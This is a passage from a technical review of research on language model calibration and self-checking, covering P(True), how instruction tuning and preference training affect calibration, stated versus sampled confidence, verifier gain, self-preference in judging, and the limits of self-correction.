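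The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. They sampled an answer, put it in a new prompt, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true", which they call P(True). Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

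Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more for short answers than for code or mathematics. Models judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model already assigns a high probability to its own mistakes. These were all base models, so a model can usefully assess its own answers without instruction tuning.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. When a model trained only on trivia was tested on arithmetic, its ability to rank problems carried over much better than its calibration did, with an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. Training on several kinds of task, including arithmetic, improved these scores to 0.987 and 0.042.

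Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, but recalculating their probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In the earlier example of reward training, that temperature would lower the favored answer's probability from 0.92 to about 0.66. Raising the temperature makes the options' probabilities more even without changing their order, so the fix suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated preferences the models already had. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature can't undo.

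OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probability the model assigned to an option generally matched the chance that the option was correct. Calibration was significantly worse afterward. On a separate set of multiple-choice exams, the base and tuned versions were equally accurate on average, so calibration apparently worsened without any large change in the model's knowledge. OpenAI did not publish enough about the training to show which stage was responsible.

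Few developers have published similar plots since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the later evidence comes from outside researchers working with open models.

### How next-token training can calibrate whole answers

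In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is a single letter, so a model that predicts tokens well can also be calibrated on answers. Calibration is harder on open questions because the probability of one answer is split among its different phrasings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. For most mathematics problems, a program compared the final answers, and for all other questions, another language model did. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model counts as right if the largest group's answer is right.

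Pretraining never refers to these groups, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated on them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to reduce its training loss. Suppose that, on questions where the largest group has probability $c$, its answer is right with frequency $a$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $c$ is

$$L(c) = -a \log c - (1-a)\log(1-c).$$

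Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{a}{c} + \frac{1-a}{1-c} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad c = a.$$

The loss $L$ is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. If a model has 70% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, $L$ is about 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces it to 0.673. The model can do this without learning any new facts, by making all phrasings of its top answer somewhat less likely whenever its confidence is 70%.

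Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on these groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is plausible, but they support it only by proving weaker claims.

It also matters whether this improvement is easy. The model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to start adjusting probabilities at the first token. It can do that only if it can already predict from the question how its answers will divide into groups by meaning, though it doesn't have to predict which group is right.

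### Testing the three predictions

The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning may break calibration, because they reward some answers over others instead of training the model to match how often each answer appears in the data. Reasoning before answering may also break it, even in a base model, because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

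Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer, for example, the model's confidence in it is only 60%. This probably also explains much of the benefit of majority voting for the Olmo 3 base model on the same problems. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they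 were overconfident on the other, harder set of problems.

To test their explanation more directly, the researchers trained a small set of added weights for each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. The training task was to predict, from a question alone, how the original model's answers would divide into groups. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. When the models reasoned before answering, both the predictions and the calibration were poor.

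To see which stage of tuning worsens calibration, the researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT still uses next-token prediction and DPO does not.

The Mistral comparison covers only one model family and one set of training data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT itself made models miscalibrated on multilingual benchmarks. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced the calibration error with minimal loss of accuracy. The multilingual and Mistral results are compatible if SFT calibrates a model to its training examples and the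 test questions differ from those examples. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data.

For this reason, they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. A base model that has often read the same false claim may repeat it in most of its samples. As *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) points out, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but those models could see the possible answers before choosing.

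Reinforcement learning need not cause overconfidence if the reward accounts for calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a reward that makes a model's samples agree more when the answer is correct than when it is wrong.

### Tuned weights and the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the three-way comparison described earlier to separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the chat template. The table gives their results on MMLU.

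| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned with plain prompt | Calibration error, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
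| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In all six pairs, accuracy rose and calibration got worse. On average, the tuned weights added 0.131 to the calibration error and the template added another 0.027. The template accounted for about half of the total increase in the two Llama pairs, but a quarter or less in the Qwen and Gemma pairs.

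The damage to calibration also varies a lot between models. With its template, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B was about as well calibrated as the Gemma 3 27B base model. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was far worse than either. These differences probably reflect the developers' training recipes.

The reported calibration errors look more like errors for the top answer alone, although the paper describes its measure as covering all four options. The tuned Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has an error of 0.421. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have an error of 0.42 on its top answers and about 0.21 across all four options. If the figure does refer to top answers, the tuned Gemma 3 4B is about as overconfident as its accuracy allows.

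### Asking a model how confident it is

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it in three ways: by P(True), by asking for a percentage, and by asking the model to choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average calibration error over the six pairs.

| Method | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, template |
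|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With a plain prompt, the tuned model did worse than its base model in all 18 combinations of model and method. The template raised the error in 12 combinations and lowered it in six. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that the problem arises partly because a model gives higher confidence to an answer shown as its own.

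The errors for percentages are so large partly because three of every four options were wrong. A model that gave 85% to every option would have an error of 0.60. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model will give low confidence to a wrong answer it is shown.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reached a more favorable conclusion about stated confidence. They tested tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on open questions. Several models didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. They compared that share with the probability a model stated for its best guess when asked for either one guess or four. The table gives the calibration errors for two models.

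| Model and test | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

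Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled confidence in every row, and asking for four guesses usually helped further, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. There were exceptions among the other models. Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess was less well calibrated than its sampled confidence on both SciQ (a set of science questions) and TruthfulQA.

These results are consistent with the finding that tuning harms calibration. Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence within the same tuned model, and did not ask base models to state their confidence. A tuned model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its own probabilities but still worse calibrated than the base model's.

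Tian and colleagues' results still conflict somewhat with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found much larger errors in tuned models' stated percentages than in their letter probabilities. The test design probably explains much of this. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess, which is often right, and their results depended on when they asked for its confidence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one guess and its confidence together, the error was 0.068 on TriviaQA and 0.234 on SciQ. When it gave its confidence in a later turn, the errors rose to 0.131 and 0.340, and the SciQ error was worse than the 0.256 from sampling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for confidence after the answer had been given.

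Ten samples also give a crude estimate of probability. If all ten agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and no change of temperature can lower it. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues couldn't correct sampled confidence as easily as Kadavath and colleagues had corrected token probabilities. Even with the best-fitting temperature, GPT-4's sampled confidence had an error of 0.334 on TruthfulQA.

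Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled confidence, but it did not always separate right answers from wrong ones better. Tian and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the questions where it was most confident, averaged over different cut-offs, so a higher score is better. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.869 with sampled confidence and 0.879 with stated confidence. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.865 with sampled confidence and 0.793 with stated confidence, even though stated confidence more than halved its calibration error. Sampled confidence would therefore have been a better guide to which of Llama's answers to check.

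### What miscalibrated probabilities still reveal

Many tuned models' probabilities remain useful for finding errors. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but among the ten most accurate, right answers had significantly higher probabilities than wrong ones in 99 of 100 tests. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.855. Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, scored 0.518, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

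More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (−0.21). Models with similar accuracy can still differ in how well their probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B both got about 67% of the questions right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.599 for SOLAR 10.7B.

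Using such probabilities requires a cut-off that suits the model. Plaut and colleagues chose cut-offs using just 20 questions with known answers, then withheld any answer whose probability fell below the cut-off. This substantially improved scores when wrong answers lost one or two points and withheld answers lost none. A user could therefore benefit from an overconfident model's probabilities without first correcting them.

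Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that much of this information remains, but they tested no base models, so they can't show whether tuning removes some of it. They also calculated AUROC across answers to different questions, so a model could score well by being less confident on hard questions, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same question.

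## Whether models can pick out their own correct answers

Researchers test whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones by having it answer the same question several times and then judge the answers. A model that can pick out the correct ones can improve its results without outside help. Base models can often do this to a small extent. Instruction tuning seems to make models better at judging other models' answers, but it doesn't reliably help them judge their own.

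### Choosing from a list

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models choose the best of their own answers from a numbered list. They measured

$$S_{\text{chosen}} - S_{\text{random}},$$

the score of the answer the model chose minus the score of an answer picked at random from the same list. A model that chooses no better than chance gets zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

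| Model | Base, random pick | Base, own choice | Difference | Tuned, random pick | Tuned, own choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 8.6 | −0.6 | 20.4 | 17.6 | −2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 22.8 | −5.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | +2.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 | −5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 | 35.0 | −3.6 | 76.9 | 77.9 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.7 | 78.8 | +1.1 | 92.2 | 92.8 | +0.6 |

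All three Llama 2 chat models chose worse than chance, and each did worse than its base model. Unreadable choices may explain some of this, because they counted as the worst answer on the list. Llama 3 doesn't show this pattern, since tuning turned the 8B model's loss into a small gain.

The other three tasks were trivia, TruthfulQA and a set of open-ended requests. In 20 comparisons across all four tasks, the tuned model gained more from choosing than its base model in seven, gained less in 12 and tied in one. This is some evidence that tuning doesn't teach models to judge their own answers, even though instruction-tuning data often include similar classification tasks.

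Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. They found only two differences significantly above zero, both on trivia (+3.2 for the Llama 2 70B base model and +2.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo). But many of the tests could easily have missed a small gain.

A model also gains less from choosing between its answers when they agree. If a model gives two answers to each question and exactly one is right on 10% of the questions, a perfect choice raises its score by five points over a random one. Tuned models' answers usually agree more than base models' do, so a difference near zero for Llama 3 70B Instruct is weak evidence about its judgment. However, this can't explain the losses of the Llama 2 chat models.

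Adding examples to the prompt didn't solve the problem. Tripling their number reduced the loss of the Llama 2 70B chat model on GSM8K from 5.9 to 3.9 points, but increased the loss of the 13B model from 5.5 to 6.8. The models chose far better than chance on trivia when Jiang and colleagues made the wrong answers more obvious by replacing them with correct answers to other questions. They could therefore follow the instructions, and had trouble mainly with mistakes that looked plausible.

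Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token pretraining may be partly responsible. On trivia and TruthfulQA, two models pretrained in other ways, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2, gained 4.2 to 6.0 points from choosing. But both are instruction-tuned, and their training data differ from Llama's, so their gains are weak evidence about the pretraining objective.

### Judging one answer at a time

Base models look more capable when they judge each answer separately. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models*, sampled 128 answers to each problem, had the same model judge each answer, and kept the ones it judged best. They define the generation-verification gap as

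$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, $\hat{u}_g$ is the score that verifier $g$ assigns to an answer, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for keeping the answer and 0 for dropping it. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is the accuracy the model gains by filtering its own answers. Their main experiments use only base models, because post-training could affect the results in ways that are hard to separate.

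One of their methods uses the probability the model assigns to "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect", much like P(True) in the confidence experiments. Another has the model write a short justification before its verdict. Both studies tested the same five Llama base models on GSM8K, so their results can be compared. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| Base model | Choosing from a list (Jiang and colleagues) | Probability of "Correct" (Song and colleagues) | Written verdict (Song and colleagues) |
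|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | +2.2 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | +5.3 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.1 | +4.5 | +3.9 |

Every model gained more in the second study. The cause is uncertain, because the studies also differ in their prompts and in the number of answers sampled, and Jiang and colleagues report that scoring each answer separately made little difference in their tests. Song and colleagues also used the cut-offs that worked best on their results, which may make the gaps look slightly larger. Still, a model that picks badly from a list may have some information about which answers are right.

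Reading the probability of "Correct" doesn't always work. The Qwen1.5 14B base model lost 5.6 points with this method at the same cut-off, but gained 1.8 points with written verdicts. Written verdicts often gave smaller gains, but those gains were more consistent.

The gap is a poor way to compare strong and weak models, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also divide each question's gap by the room left for improvement. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 80% to 85%, the relative gap is 25%. When models rated answers from 1 to 10 after some reasoning, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The smallest models mostly gained nothing. The ability to judge answers seems to develop during pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

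### Facts and puzzles

Whether self-checking helps also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen2 base models gained less than one point from filtering, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues' explanation is that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Kadavath and colleagues found that base models' P(True) helps to identify right answers. Song and colleagues' result need not conflict with this, because it comes from comparing answers to the same question, where knowing which questions are hard doesn't help.

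Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but on four-by-four puzzles only a few of the largest models gained much from filtering. One of these was Qwen2 72B, which Song and colleagues also tested in its instruction-tuned form. The base model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17.0 points from filtering, while the tuned model solved 8.2% and gained 23.0 points.

This comparison favors the tuned model, and it is unusually clean because the two models started from almost the same accuracy. But it covers only one pair of models on 288 puzzles, and the 7B versions gained almost nothing before or after tuning.

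Song and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5 base models on answers that the models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Accuracy on one attempt rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments. When they filtered the 7B model's answers using the true solutions instead, that share did not fall. In this case, at least, the model lost useful variety because it trained on wrong answers that it had accepted.

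### What a second look adds

A separate check is useful only if it adds information beyond the answer's own probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared these two signals on five small models. Software chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, and the model then judged whether that option was correct. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for three of the models, where 0.5 is chance.

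| Model and test | Probability of the answer | Model's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

The check helped Qwen greatly on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's check did worse than chance, tending to rate wrong answers above right ones. The distilled DeepSeek model's check did no better than chance on TruthfulQA, even though the model had learned from a reasoning model's output. On ARC-Challenge, its check did worse than the answer's probability.

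The gain for Qwen may come partly from how the software chose the answers. Average probability per token can favor an option the model would not have picked if asked directly, and the model may easily recognize such an option as wrong. In many cases, adding up the log-probabilities without dividing by length gave a better signal than the check. Phalod tested no matched base and tuned pairs, so the differences between these models can't show what tuning did.

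### Judging a fixed set of answers

When a model judges its own answers, tuning changes both the answers and how the model judges them. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by giving every model the same roughly 3,800 answers to judge and correct. The answers came from eight models in the Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT families, so each model was mostly judging other models' work.

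They scored critiques by how well models identified wrong answers. If $P$ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and $R$ is the share of wrong answers that the model flags, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The score for corrections is the percentage of answers that were right afterwards. The table gives both scores for base and tuned models whose prompts included solved examples.

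| Model | Critique, base | Critique, tuned | Correction, base | Correction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.5 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.0 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |

Llama 2's chat versions scored higher than their base models on critique but lower on correction. Mixtral's tuned version scored ten points lower than its base model on critique but higher on correction. Lin and colleagues write that RLHF models consistently outperform base models at both. For correction, their figures support this only when the researchers limited the corrections to answers known to be wrong, and even then the chat models led by less than two points.

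About 48% of the original answers were right, so all the Llama 2 models, base and tuned, made the set less accurate.

The critique scores also have a serious weakness. About 52% of the answers were wrong, so a model that flagged every answer as wrong would score 68, higher than any model in the table. A low score may only mean that a model rarely flags answers. Vicuna 13B, another model tuned from Llama, flagged 22% of the answers with one prompt and less than 5% with another. Llama 2 13B's 15-point improvement could come from flagging more answers, telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately, or both.

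### Verifier gain

A more practical measure is how much a verifier would improve the final answers. Suppose a system keeps sampling answers to a problem until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the precision of the accepted answers, meaning the share of them that are right, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. If the solver is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

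$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a.$$

The table works this out for three cases.

| Solver accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% | 22 points |
| 80% | 95% | 60% | 84% | 86% | 6 points |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 86% | 92% | 12 points |

From the first row to the second, verifier accuracy rises from 82% to 84% while the gain falls from 22 points to 6. The second verifier's accuracy is high because it approves a strong solver's many right answers, but it also approves most of the wrong ones.

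The third row keeps the first verifier's rates and changes only the solver. The gain still falls to 12 points, because a stronger solver leaves fewer wrong answers to remove. The stronger solver therefore accounts for about 10 of the 16 points lost between the first two rows, and the other 6 come from the verifier's worse judgment.

Another limitation of verifier gain is that it pools answers to all problems. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A verifier accepts every answer to an easy problem and a tenth of the answers to a hard one, whether or not they are right. About 83% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 33 points over the solver's 50%. But resampling until the verifier accepts an answer would leave accuracy at 50%, because the verifier doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones to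 the same problem.

Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, against real resampling. They tried all 144 combinations of solver and verifier from 12 tuned models, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. The measure seems to rank combinations correctly, though the size of a predicted gain may be less reliable.

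### What post-training did to Qwen's judgment

The full study covered 37 models, 21 post-trained and 16 base. Each solved problems from nine tasks, and the models judged both their own answers and one another's. Three tasks were synthetic (logic puzzles, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two were mathematics tests (GSM8K and AIME), and the other four tested common sense or specialist knowledge.

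Among the post-trained models, better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they did not gain more from checking their own work. They were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers or those from models in the same family. Checking answers from other families gave the largest gains.

In the comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, post-training made both families better at solving problems and less likely to reject their own right answers. But it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and lowered the gain from self-checking. When the same models checked answers from other families, post-training raised the gain, especially for Qwen3.

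Tuning may have lowered the gain from self-checking without damaging the models' judgment. Part of the drop is the arithmetic effect of making fewer mistakes. That effect doesn't explain why the tuned models accept wrong answers at a higher rate, because the rate counts only wrong answers. But tuning also changes which answers are wrong. A tuned Qwen model no longer makes many of the base model's obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

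Song and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they kept the verifier the same, the gap shrank as the solver got stronger. When they instead kept the solver the same, stronger verifiers produced larger gaps.

Having base and tuned models check the same answers would separate their judgment from the difficulty of the mistakes. The cross-family test comes close to this for Qwen3, since 26 of the models whose answers were checked were the same for the base and tuned verifiers. The tuned verifiers did better, but the test probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. It counts base and tuned models as separate families, so the tuned Qwen3 verifiers also checked answers from the weaker base versions, while the base verifiers checked answers from the stronger tuned ones.

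These results suggest that post-training made Qwen better at judging answers in general, but that the post-trained model makes mistakes that are hard for it to recognize.

### Mistakes that look right to the verifier

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models accept answers because those answers resemble their own. They used embeddings to measure how similar the solutions were between pairs of different post-trained models. The verifier accepted wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. For models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

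They describe this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. A simpler explanation is that similar models are missing the same facts. If two models both treat every fourth year as a leap year, each will accept the other's wrong date for a question about 1900. A verifier that checks the answer by solving the problem the same way will make this mistake even if it has no bias towards familiar reasoning.

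Studies of self-preference, in which a model judging two answers favors its own, face a similar difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model could be right to prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of this was justified because their answers were better. Models still favored their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at solving. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

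This last finding makes it less likely that tuned models simply favor their own text. If more reasoning helps a model reject its wrong answer, at least some of the original error came from insufficient checking.

### Checking while solving

Lu and colleagues propose another reason why strong reasoning models gain so little from checking their answers. The models may have already checked them while writing their solutions. The researchers searched the solutions of the 21 post-trained models for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

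The pattern matches the gains from self-checking, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek almost entirely lacked and the two older families had to some degree. But searching for phrases is a crude test, since it would count the word "wait" in a problem about a bus stop and miss a model that recalculates a result without announcing it. The count also excludes base models, so it doesn't show how much of this behavior post-training added. Some recent base models were already trained on demonstrations of checking, as the Olmo 3 training data showed.

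These checks also rarely correct anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that reasoning models produce after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% confirmed the existing answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would presumably have been more useful.

A weaker form of Lu and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this finding. A model that has just confirmed a wrong answer is likely to confirm it again when asked whether it is correct, even if the first check was useless. The high rate of checking could therefore help explain the low gains, but it wouldn't show that these models find their mistakes while solving problems.

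Training models to check answers may work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models only to judge their own solutions improved their problem solving about as much as training them to solve problems did.

### From judging to correcting

A model with poor judgment can make its answers worse by trying to correct them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a problem, review the answer for mistakes, and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

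| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

No model became more accurate by reviewing its own answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and its changes were more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The researchers tried three ways of asking GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 for a review, and all three lowered accuracy. The models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 200 problems each, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but Llama 2's drop is far too large for that. The same Llama 2 model also lost the most accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' test on these problems.

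A strong model can lower its accuracy by revising its own answers, even if it reviews them fairly well. Suppose a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 16 points and loses 3, but if it starts at 90%, it gains 4 and loses 4.5. As post-training makes a model more accurate, it has to change its answers more carefully to avoid lowering its accuracy.

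Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the true answers to decide when to stop. With the true answers used this way, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without them, its CommonSenseQA score fell to 41.8% after two reviews. Much of this difference arises because stopping at a correct answer keeps the model from changing it. On a multiple-choice test, a signal that an answer is wrong also rules out one option.

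Other reported gains came from weak first prompts. In one task, the model had to write text that included a given set of concepts, and self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction. Adding self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

Having several copies of a model debate didn't solve the problem either. Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses. A majority vote among nine separate answers, which doesn't require the model to recognize a mistake, reached 88.2%.

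More recent work also finds that models can correct more errors than they can detect. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning one step at a time. If an answer was wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step, went back to the step before it, and continued from there.

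When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, this procedure improved results by 15% to 31%. Some of the improvement would have come from repeated attempts alone, because the process stopped as soon as an answer was right. But models corrected more answers when their reasoning was split into separate steps than when it was one continuous text, even though both versions let them try again, so being able to locate the mistake seems to have helped.

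When the models weren't told which answers were wrong, they had to decide whether to look for a mistake. In this setting, the method did as well as or better than existing ways of having a model revise its whole answer. Samanta and colleagues still identify deciding whether to look for a mistake as the main obstacle, because a model that accepts its wrong answer won't correct it.

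## What happens when the same error is the model's own or the user's

Models find fewer of their own errors than of other models' errors, but their own errors may be harder for them to recognize. Researchers can test this by keeping the error the same and changing only who appears to have made it. This is easy with an instruction-tuned model, because the chat template lets researchers put the same text in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Tuned models correct far fewer errors in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Establishing whether tuning causes this difference is harder, because a base model has no user or assistant turns.

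### The same error in two turns

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted wrong answers in conversations with 14 open instruction-tuned models. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, the assistant's turn begins with "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. The model succeeds if it ends up at the right answer. Tsui calls the shortfall in the assistant's turn the self-correction blind spot:

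$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in assistant's turn})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}.$$

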